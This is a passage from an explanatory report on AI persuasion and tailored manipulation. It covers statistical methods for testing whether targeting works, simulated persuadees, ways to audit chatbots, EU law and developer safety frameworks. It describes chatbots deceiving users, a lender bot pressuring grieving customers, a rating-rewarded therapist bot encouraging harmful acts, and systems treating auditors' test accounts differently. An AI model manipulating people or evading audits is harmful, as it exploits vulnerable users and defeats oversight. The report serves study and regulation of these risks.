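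Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot subtle and did not instruct it to predict which argument would work on whom. Their results are good evidence against large effects from slipping politics into everyday conversations, but they are less reassuring about subjects on which people seek advice. On the same platform, 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, while 4.5% concerned everyday money and work. An assistant with a hidden interest in selling loans would therefore have many more opportunities to persuade people than one with a hidden view on abortion. In Sabour and colleagues' study, participants were already asking for advice when the assistant misled them.

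Election results and polls reveal little about fraud, because a few hundred victims among 100,000 people would not show up in them. Small groups could therefore suffer serious harm without any visible mass persuasion, though its absence isn't evidence of such harm.

Others reply that attention may not remain scarce. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI could come to influence a person's friends and social media as well as the person, so that avoiding it might be impossible. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates today's AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion overall, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects than to experiments. Linch also notes that the donations in the contest between AI and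 professional canvassers were fractions of a pound. But ethical rules keep most experiments honest, and real manipulators will lie, as the Reddit accounts did. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders. The midterms don't test this forecast, because it concerns future systems.

### Using the same predictions to help

Much of the research on predicting responses comes from health coaching, where the person has usually chosen the goal. Someone who signs up for an exercise service wants to exercise more, and a reminder that suits them can help. The benefits so far are modest (a couple of hundred extra steps a day in the largest trial), but so are the risks if the messages are true and people can ignore them. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced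 belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

A good goal doesn't make every means acceptable. A coach that invents a medical study to get someone walking has still deceived them.

Predictions about vulnerability can also protect people. If a bank used the screen in the earlier example to delay unusual transfers and phone the customer, it would reach 1,600 of the 2,000 people at risk. It would also bother 4,900 others, most of whom would probably mind a phone call less than a blocked account.

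## How can one tell whether the predictions are right?

To choose between telling someone a story and showing them an endorsement, a charity needs to know how differently that person would respond to the two, so it has to check how well a system predicts that difference. A system could correctly predict 90% of the time whether someone will donate and still be unable to choose between the two.

### Why successful conversations mislead

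One can also look through finished conversations for the tactics that went with success. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots built on seven recent models argued with people about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten tactics. The table shows how much further people's attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position, on a five-point scale, for each extra point in a tactic's rating.

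| Tactic | Attitude change per rating point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action | +0.379 | 0.337 to 0.421 |
| Sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 | −0.013 to 0.026 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | −0.117 | −0.152 to −0.082 |
| Argumentative framing | −0.334 | −0.365 to −0.303 |

A call to action is a suggestion such as phoning a state representative. A rating of 5 rather than 1 for calls to action is associated with a shift of about 1.5 points, on a scale where the largest possible shift is four. This is probably because chatbots suggest phone calls to people who have started to agree, and rebut people who keep disagreeing. If the suggestion caused the shift, a chatbot could win many people over just by telling them to make a phone call, which is unlikely.

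A tactic with no effect can still be strongly associated with persuasion if the chatbot uses it more often on receptive people. In a hypothetical study, 100 receptive people move one point whatever the chatbot does, and 100 resistant people never move. The chatbot makes a call to action to 80 of the receptive people and 20 of the resistant ones. The people who hear it move 0.8 points on average and the others move 0.2, a gap of 0.6 points.

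Chen, Kalla and Le warn about this problem and describe their figures as associations. Comparing only conversations with the same model and prompt barely changed the figures, but the problem remains because it comes from how each person responds during the conversation. More data wouldn't remove it either.

Finding the same association twice is also weak evidence that a tactic causes the outcome. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that appeals to credibility were associated with less persuasion in 32 of their own conversations and in 750 debates from the earlier GPT-4 experiment. Persuaders in both datasets may have appealed to credibility when their other arguments were failing.

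### Comparing predicted and observed effects

In a sound test, the system records its prediction for each person before a random draw decides which tactic that person gets. The results can show whether the predictions were right for groups of people, but not for any individual.

Suppose the charity uses its extraversion regression to predict the story's effect on 10,000 new people, then sends half of them the story and half the endorsement. It ranks everyone by predicted effect, divides them into five groups of 2,000, and compares the donation rates after the two messages within each group. The results might look like this, in percentage points:

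| Group | Predicted effect of the story | Observed effect | Predicted overall gain if this group and those above get the story | Observed overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | +3.6 | +0.6 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| Second | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.74 | −0.08 |
| Third | −2.0 | −2.1 | +0.34 | −0.50 |
| Fourth | −4.1 | −3.0 | −0.48 | −1.10 |
| Lowest fifth | −7.6 | −4.5 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The predictions rank the groups correctly and get the average right, but they exaggerate the differences between people by about a factor of two. Because of this, the charity would send the story to the top two groups expecting to gain 0.74 percentage points over sending everyone the endorsement, but would lose 0.08 points instead.

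Even 10,000 people give only a rough check of the predictions. Each group's observed effect has a standard error of about 1.8 pp, so the charity can't be sure that the story helps the top group at all. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 5.1 pp, with a standard error of about 2.5 pp, which is modest evidence that the ranking is better than chance.

An uplift curve plots the last column against the share of people who get the story. It starts at zero, where everyone gets the endorsement, and ends at −2.0, where everyone gets the story. A random ranking would roughly follow a straight line between those points, reaching −0.4 when a fifth of people get the story. The charity's curve stays above that line but never rises more than 0.12 pp above zero. A company could truthfully advertise that its system beats random targeting by a wide margin, even though the system adds almost nothing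 to the best single tactic.

Errors in a model's predictions make people look more different from each other than they are, and make their responses to different messages look less alike. Both effects inflate the expected gain from tailoring. Shchetkina and Berman faced this problem in the flu-vaccination trials, so they sorted the people who had received each message into ten groups by predicted vaccination rate and measured how much the groups' actual rates varied. This tests the predictions for each message separately, so a system can pass while getting the differences between messages wrong.

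### Testing a policy on old data

A charity that has already sent messages at random can estimate how well a new policy would have done. Suppose it sent 500 people the story and 500 the endorsement, and a policy developed on other data would have sent the story to 700 of these 1,000 people and the endorsement to 300.

| | Donated after the story | Donated after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy picks the story | 60 of 350 | 45 of 350 |
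| Policy picks the endorsement | 25 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Everyone | 85 of 500 (17%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |

By chance, 500 people got the message that the policy would have picked for them, and 90 of these donated (60 + 30). Each had a 50% chance of getting that message, so each stands for two people. The policy's estimated value, meaning the donation rate if the charity used it on everyone, is

90 / 0.5 / 1,000 = 18%.

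In general, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ Yᵢ / e(Tᵢ),

where the sum covers only the people whose actual message Tᵢ matches the policy's choice, Yᵢ is 1 if the person donated and 0 if not, and e(Tᵢ) is the probability of getting that message. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, or off-policy evaluation.

The best single tactic, the story, has a rate of 17%, so the policy seems to gain one percentage point. The standard error of the policy's 18% is about 1.7 points, but the gain is slightly less uncertain because the 350 people who got the story and would also have got it under the policy count towards both rates. The whole gain comes from the bottom row of choices, where 30 of 150 people donated after the endorsement and 25 of 150 after the story. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −1.6 to +3.6 points.

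A new trial comparing the policy with the story would need roughly 23,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 18%. Most of them would get the story in either arm, so the charity could instead randomise only the people for whom the policy picks the endorsement. If the old data are right, the difference among them is 3.3 points, and about 2,100 per arm would be enough. The charity would need to profile around 14,000 people to find enough of them.

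Testing many messages makes old data less informative. In the Walmart trial, customers could get any of 22 messages or none, so if these were about equally likely, only one person in 23 got what a given policy would have chosen. Shchetkina and Berman set aside about 207,000 customers for testing, which leaves roughly 9,000 matches, and this is why even a trial that large gave standard errors of half a point. They picked the best single message using the other customers, so that luck in the test data wouldn't make it look better than it was.

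The same problem is worse in conversations, because the tactic has to match the policy being tested at every turn. If a chatbot chooses between two tactics at random in each of seven turns, only about one conversation in 128 will match a given policy throughout. A model can predict how the missing conversations would have turned out, but then the estimate depends on the model.

When a bandit algorithm has chosen the tactics, the charity needs a record of the probability of each choice to weight the responses. Someone who got the endorsement with only a 5% chance of getting it counts as 20 people, so a handful of donors can decide the result. If the bandit never tried a tactic on a certain type of person, no weighting can show how those people would have responded to it.

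### A trial with mismatched tactics

The most convincing test randomly assigns new people to three groups. In the first, each person gets the tactic that the system predicts will work best on them. In the second, everyone gets the best single tactic, which the researchers choose beforehand. In the third, people get mismatched tactics. For example, the researchers could pair them up and give each person the tactic that the system chose for the other. The first and third groups then get each tactic about equally often, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from which person got which tactic.

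| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Tailored beats both other arms | The system knows what works on whom, and it is worth using |
| Tailored beats mismatched but not the best single tactic | The predictions contain information, but too little to be useful |
| Tailored and mismatched do equally well, and both beat the best single tactic | The advantage comes from something else, such as longer messages |

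Researchers could also give people in the third arm whichever tactic the system predicts will work worst. This makes a difference easier to detect but exaggerates the harm from ordinary mistakes, as the cancer-charity study probably did.

People in all three arms should answer the same profiling questions, because being asked about your personality or your reasons could affect how you respond. Conversations in every arm should also have the same limits on length and number of turns. Otherwise, the tailored chatbot might persuade more people just by talking more.

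### New topics, later months and real outcomes

A system can pass this test but still fail when the charity changes its campaign. If researchers train it on some conversations about cancer and test it on other conversations about cancer, they learn how well it predicts persuasion on that topic. To find out whether its predictions about people hold more widely, they have to leave whole topics out of the training data and test it on those. For the same reason, they should test it on conversations from later months and with different persuaders.

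The best single tactic for one model may be a poor choice for its successor, so a persuasion profile may need new data whenever the model changes. In the 2026 benchmark, Chen, Kalla and Le randomly gave the chatbots either a plain instruction to persuade or the prompt to use information that had been the most effective in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Averaged over the models, the information prompt no longer helped. With GPT-5, the plain prompt raised the share of people who agreed with the chatbot by 20.4 percentage points, and the information prompt raised it by only 11.0. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt (12.7 against 17.1 points). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with it (20.3 against 17.4 points), though that difference could be chance.

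Researchers also have to decide what counts as persuasion. The seven studies in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis used measures ranging from attitude change and compliance to people's ratings of how effective a message was. Ratings are easy to collect but can change for reasons other than persuasion. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the heart rate and pupil sensing, the chatbot's lead in ratings shrank. They found no clear evidence that its effect on attitudes changed (p = 0.20), but with only 24 participants they could easily have missed a change.

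The timing of the measurement also matters. Moore and colleagues asked people for their belief after every message. About half hardly changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then partly changed it back, so a system would look more persuasive in the middle of a conversation than at the end. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that asking so often may itself change the answers. A trial could therefore ask only some participants during the conversation and everyone again weeks later.

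### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Researchers can try both tactics on a simulated persuadee from the same starting point, which they can't do with a real person. They give a language model Ben's profile and tell it the story, then start again and give it the endorsement instead. This is useful only if the difference between the two outcomes matches the difference the tactics produce in real people like Ben.

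Language models are fairly good at predicting average effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that correlations stayed high for studies released after GPT-4's training data ended, but were lower in 15 "megastudies" that each tested many interventions. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones.

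Tailoring requires predicting how effects differ between people, which is harder. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), GPT-4's predictions in this research correlated poorly with the real differences between demographic groups and with the results of field experiments. A charity could therefore use GPT-4 to shortlist tactics to use on everyone, but it would have little reason to trust GPT-4's predictions about which people should get a different tactic.

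Realistic answers are not good evidence that a simulation gets effects right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers commonly show that simulated answers resemble human ones in a related setting, then treat the two as interchangeable. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this is safe. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries took part in one of 11 climate interventions or a control group. Three small language models predicted each person's answers from a profile.

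On a 100-point scale, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points, only slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the accuracy of the models' answers was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of their estimated effects (0.10). Giving the models examples of similar people's answers made their own answers more realistic but made their estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

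The models also overstated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among simulated ones. A persuader who relied on the models could mistake a tactic that changes opinions for one that gets people to act.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that uses extensive information about one real person to predict how they would answer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and preferences. They then compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies.

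| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale. A score of 0.75 is only 0.12 higher than random answers would get, and a twin given 500 answers was no more accurate than a model given 14 demographic facts. Correlation matters more for tailoring, because it measures how well the twins' predictions capture differences between people. The extra answers raised it only to about 0.2, and none of the other models tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised it above 0.232.

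These correlations are for people's answers, not for how their answers would differ between two messages. Suppose a twin could predict the effect of the charity's story with a correlation of 0.2, and the true effects varied as much as in the extraversion regression. Using the twin to choose messages would then bring in about one extra donation for every 60,000 people. If the story and the endorsement worked equally well on average, it would bring in about one for every 300, because a weak prediction is more useful when neither tactic has an overall advantage.

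Twins may also reproduce textbook findings. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly favoured the default option in a well-known experiment, but not in a new experiment on defaults. The first experiment was probably in the models' training data. A simulated person might likewise respond to authority or consensus because the model was trained on Cialdini's work, so researchers should test it on tactics and messages whose results nobody has published.

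*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) suggests expressing a model's accuracy as a number of people. For tailoring, researchers would have the language model predict a tactic's effect on people with given traits. They would then find how many people an experiment would need for an ordinary machine learning method to predict those effects equally well from its data. If that number is 200, a charity with data on 10,000 people has little use for the language model's predictions. By a similar calculation, Peng and colleagues' digital twins estimated the average answer to a question about as well as a survey of ten people would.

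A charity can also combine results from real and simulated people. Suppose the story raises donations by 3 points among the people the charity has tested and by 6 points among their simulated versions. If it raises donations by 5 points among simulated versions of everyone on the charity's list, the combined estimate is 3 + (5 − 6) = 2 points. This method uses the simulation only to estimate the difference between the tested people and the full list, so much of the simulation's exaggeration cancels out.

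*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) uses this method for samples that overrepresent some kinds of people. It also reports that correcting simulated effects with human answers from 25% of the sample halved their typical error, from 0.224 to 0.112. This shows that human data improve a simulation, but the combination is worth the trouble only if it is more accurate than the same human data alone.

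### Simulated persuadees in conversation

A conversation gives a simulated persuadee more chances to behave unlike a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had changed the original poster's mind and one that had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

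Some of this disagreement may have arisen because posters never read the unsuccessful reply. But the models also systematically gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so a system that learned from them would use too many endorsements and too few stories. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so checking one simulated persuadee against another would miss these errors.

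Moore and colleagues found an even simpler failure when they compared GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the statement under discussion. The repetition changed an ordinary simulated persuadee's views more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, the persuadee's agreement with government censorship of the internet rose from 3% to 92%, although the repetitive persuader was supposed to be arguing against it.

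The researchers also built a simulated persuadee that tracks several related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. Repetition changed its beliefs less than GPT-5 did. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked first or second with the ordinary simulated persuadees but last with the new one. A company's choice of persuader could therefore depend on which simulation it used, and training policies on simulated persuadees could produce tactics that work only on them.

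It is harder to show that the new persuadee predicts people better than the ordinary simulation does. A language model rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), and those of the ordinary simulation at 65. But when Moore and colleagues compared both simulations with real people who had started with similar beliefs, the average errors were nearly the same (0.143 and 0.145). They call this comparison a pilot because it covered only one topic and 76 people.

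Making a simulated persuadee more rational might not help either. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded 66% of real people and human persuaders persuaded 45%. Both often succeeded with messages that would not have persuaded the study's simulated rational listener. The amount of information may have partly persuaded people, even when the information wasn't what they needed to know.

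These problems make it hard to interpret benchmarks that use only simulated people. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on nearly 700 cases in which they had to change a simulated client's opinion, help with a psychological problem or get the client to agree to an everyday request. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 played every client, each with a detailed profile, and also scored the results. Letting the tested models see the client's profile raised their persuasion scores by 18.24% on average.

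This is weaker support for tailoring than it looks, because the persuader's profile of the client tells it what the client has been instructed to care about, whereas a real person's profile leaves out most of what determines their response. Han and colleagues compared simulated clients with real people who had the same profiles, and the persuasion scores correlated at about 0.45. However, the comparison involved only five people and 50 conversations, and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored the real conversations too, so the result doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments with real people, information about the person helped much less.

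## How can outsiders audit such a system, and what do the rules require?

A company can test its chatbot's predictions in a randomised trial because it controls which tactic each person gets. Regulators, journalists and customers usually see only the replies. A lender's chatbot can do a lot of harm even if its predictions are poor, so their accuracy matters less to an auditor than how the system uses them. An auditor needs to know whether the system adapts its tactics to the person, which traits it uses, whose goal it serves and which groups it harms. An exercise coaching chatbot that learns which reminders suit a customer may be doing just what she signed up for, so an auditor can conclude little from evidence of adaptation without also knowing the goal and the harm.

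### Testing from the outside

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's chatbot puts more pressure on people who have recently lost a partner. She can open pairs of test accounts that send the same messages, except that one mentions a recent funeral and the other a recent house move. If the replies differ consistently across pairs, that detail is the likely reason.

A single pair of conversations shows very little, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the chatbot warns that an offer is about to end in 30% of conversations with bereaved people and 20% of those with people who have moved, the auditor needs about 290 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Labelling errors raise that number. If the person labelling the transcripts misses a fifth of the real warnings and wrongly sees a warning in a tenth of the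 other conversations, the rates will look like 31% and 24%, and the auditor will need about 640 conversations of each kind.

If she compares many traits and tactics at once, she should expect a few false alarms and repeat any suspicious comparisons on new accounts.

An auditor can't detect a persuasion profile using new accounts, because they have no earlier responses to base one on. To look for one, the auditor can have one account accept only offers that cite an expert and another accept only offers that mention other customers. If the chatbot starts citing experts more often to the first account, it is learning from responses.

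Finding no difference is weak evidence that the chatbot treats people alike. A real widower may also write at odd hours and ask different questions, and a system that relies on the whole pattern may not react to one added sentence. The paired conversations can also diverge after the chatbot's first reply, because each account then has to respond to something different. If a language model writes those responses, they may be as unrealistic as those of other simulated persuadees. The company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently.

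Measuring harm requires real people, because test accounts have no savings to lose or beliefs to change. Google DeepMind (2026) used a design that outsiders could copy. It measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to no AI, an AI that steered them explicitly, or an AI that steered them less explicitly, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. The aim was to learn how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well they work. But a short study of a model doesn't test a product that has had months to build profiles of its customers.

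### Reading the logs

An auditor with a company's records can compare how often the chatbot used each tactic with different groups of customers. A difference may have an innocent cause. For example, if older customers ask more about pensions, the chatbot may cite experts to them more often because of the subject, not their age. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing customers who opened with similar messages.

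Tactic rates don't measure harm, and average outcomes can hide it. Suppose the lender keeps a random group of customers on an untailored version of its chatbot, and 0.7% of them fall seriously behind on a loan, compared with 1.0% of those who get the tailored version. Most customers would notice no difference, but tailoring would have caused three more in every thousand to fall seriously behind. Detecting this takes about 15,000 customers in each group, which a large lender has. If the lender never kept an untailored group, the auditor would have to guess how customers would have fared without tailoring.

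The auditor also has to choose the right groups to compare. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. They then searched for traits that predicted how far people moved. Beliefs after the two kinds of conversation differed by an estimated 17.5 points (out of 100) in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI moved further, while frequent users of AI moved less. Age, race, religiosity and political identification did not reliably predict how far people moved. An audit that compared only age and ethnic groups could therefore have missed the people the chatbot influenced most.

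Checking whether a company misuses sensitive traits can require collecting data on them. A company that has never recorded its customers' religion can't report which tactics it used on each religious group. The auditor could infer religion from customers' messages, but wrong guesses would make any difference in tactics between the groups look smaller than it is. The guesses would also create a new file of people's probable religions, which somebody could leak or use to tailor persuasion.

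Asking volunteers for their traits is less intrusive. An independent body could keep the answers, match them to the logs and publish only totals for large groups. But volunteers may not resemble other customers, and the people a system exploits may be among the least likely to volunteer. The logs also contain only what the company chose to record.

### Looking inside the system

An auditor with inside access can read the chatbot's instructions and its reward, which are the best evidence of whose goal it serves. A chatbot that is rewarded for every signed loan, and not penalized when the borrower defaults, serves the lender. A reward that looks harmless can still teach a system to manipulate people. The simulated therapist that encouraged 2% of its users to do harmful things was rewarded only for good ratings.

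Stored profiles show which traits a company records and whether one service uses profiles from another. But the absence of stored profiles doesn't rule out tailoring, because a language model can adapt to a conversation without storing anything.

Ablation means removing part of a system to see what changes. The auditor could take 1,000 real conversations, stop each at the same point, and have the chatbot write the next reply many times with the customer's data and many times without it. She should also try it with another customer's data, since removing the data shortens the chatbot's instructions, and that alone may change its behavior. With enough replies, she can detect differences of one or two percentage points. Detecting differences that small through test accounts would take many thousands of conversations.

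Deleting a customer's age from the file leaves clues to it in their writing, so the chatbot may still be tailoring its replies by age. Each test also ends after one reply, because nobody knows what the customer would have written next. The company might also give the auditor a different version from the one its customers use. The auditor can check for this at little expense by sending the same messages through ordinary accounts.

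### What the AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines on the Act set these conditions for the ban to apply:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
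- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, so that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Tailoring messages is neither necessary nor sufficient to break this rule. Intent isn't necessary either, so a company could break it with a chatbot that learned from people's ratings to manipulate them, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

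The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Tailoring that led hundreds of older customers to take loans they couldn't repay might well count as significantly harmful. A shift of 0.43 points in people's average opinion on a policy probably wouldn't, since the guidelines distinguish material distortion from minor influence. Under the guidelines, an appeal to emotion is also lawful if the system is transparent and gives accurate information.

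Showing that people made a decision they "would not otherwise have made" requires a comparison with what they would have done without the technique. Nobody can observe what an individual borrower would have done, but the lender's untailored group would provide the comparison for borrowers as a whole. The words "reasonably likely" and "plausible" suggest that regulators need less than a randomised trial, but how much less is uncertain because the guidelines aren't binding and the courts have the final say.

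Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. One example in the guidelines is a system that targets people in low-income areas with advertisements for predatory financial products.

Grief isn't on that list, so a lender that offers a man a loan in the week after his wife's funeral might not violate Article 5(1)(b). Article 5(1)(a) could still apply because, under the guidelines, exploiting a person's situation is a manipulative technique. National authorities enforce both bans and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

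### Rules on profiling and advertising

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the personal data behind a profile, whether or not the company uses AI. It requires companies to process data fairly, which rules out uses that are misleading, unexpected or unjustifiably harmful to the person. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a "significant effect" is broader than the AI Act's "significant harm". For example, using profiles to target voters could significantly affect them without causing significant harm.

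The GDPR also gives people the right to get a copy of the data a company holds about them and to object to profiling for direct marketing. A customer who suspects that her exercise coach keeps a persuasion profile can ask to see it.

Stricter rules apply to political advertising. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has let advertisers use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected the data from the person and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It bans profiling that uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or political opinions, even with consent. These rules clearly cover a paid ad that a campaign shows only to certain voters, but it is less clear how they apply to an assistant that works a political argument into an ordinary conversation.

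The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. In November 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on updated guidelines for doing this, with a focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026).

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law may soon change too. Under the existing Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority has to show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision, but doesn't have to prove significant harm. The average consumer is a poor standard for judging a message that a system wrote to manipulate one particular person.

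The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is still a proposal, on which the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through its articles, several of which concern tailored persuasion:

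- Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The current ban covers only online platforms, while this one would cover every trader with an online interface.
- Article 12 would ban targeting ads through profiling that uses sensitive data, or at people whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors.
- Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to harm people whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable.

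Article 12 would not restrict most persuasion profiles. For example, a note that a customer responds well to experts contains nothing about her health, religion or politics. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain that ban.

However, the proposal would broaden the description of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgment is impaired by a serious misfortune, which should cover the grieving man. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make almost anyone vulnerable for a while, and that companies can infer this from people's behaviour. If so, a test that requires a serious misfortune leaves out many people whom a chatbot could exploit while they are vulnerable.

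She also criticises the proposal for relying on people to protect themselves. For addictive features such as autoplay and certain AI interactions, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. People would also have little reason to look for an off switch for tailoring if they didn't know that a chatbot was adapting to them.

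### How AI developers treat manipulation

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety framework that covers harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most specific about when a model becomes dangerous. It sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to make a written case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

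Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. For biological and similar weapons, but not for manipulation, the framework has a second, lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

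OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that such risks don't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and often need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". He found this unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its other policies.

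OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, does include harmful manipulation. OpenAI has defined levels of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument makes sense for influence campaigns, where the danger often comes from how people use many accounts together, but it is less convincing for a model's tendency to mislead individuals, which Google DeepMind and others have measured in experiments.

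Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's law and other requirements. The framework covers harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The company says it uses a tiered system to evaluate models for these risks. Anthropic also has a separate voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for what it considers best practice beyond the legal requirements.

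These frameworks focus on very large harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the earlier fraud example, a screened message produced 320 victims in a population of 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would have 320,000 victims. Their losses would total $1 billion if each lost about $3,100, but it isn't clear whether hundreds of thousands of separate conversations would count as one incident. Ordinary consumer law is therefore likely to matter more for people who lose a few thousand dollars to a manipulative chatbot.

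### Which safeguards work?

Two of the most obvious safeguards are telling people that a message is meant to persuade them and involving them in choosing the tactic. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) reports two studies in which disclosure could reduce compliance, while involving people in the choice could increase it.

Letting people choose which tactic is used on them can make a persuader more effective. This helps a customer whose exercise coach asks whether she would rather hear from experts or from other users, because she wants to exercise more. But if a lender asked her the same question, she might become more likely to take a loan she doesn't need. To protect her, the system would also have to let her choose what it tries to achieve and whether it tailors its messages to her at all.

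Disclosure can help, but the later experiments on body sensing and microtargeting had mixed results. Companies also have little reason to disclose anything unless a rule requires it.

Costello and colleagues tested a different safeguard by instructing the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how much conversations with GPT-4o changed people's belief in a conspiracy theory, in points on a 100-point scale. Language models with internet access checked the chatbot's claims.

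| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

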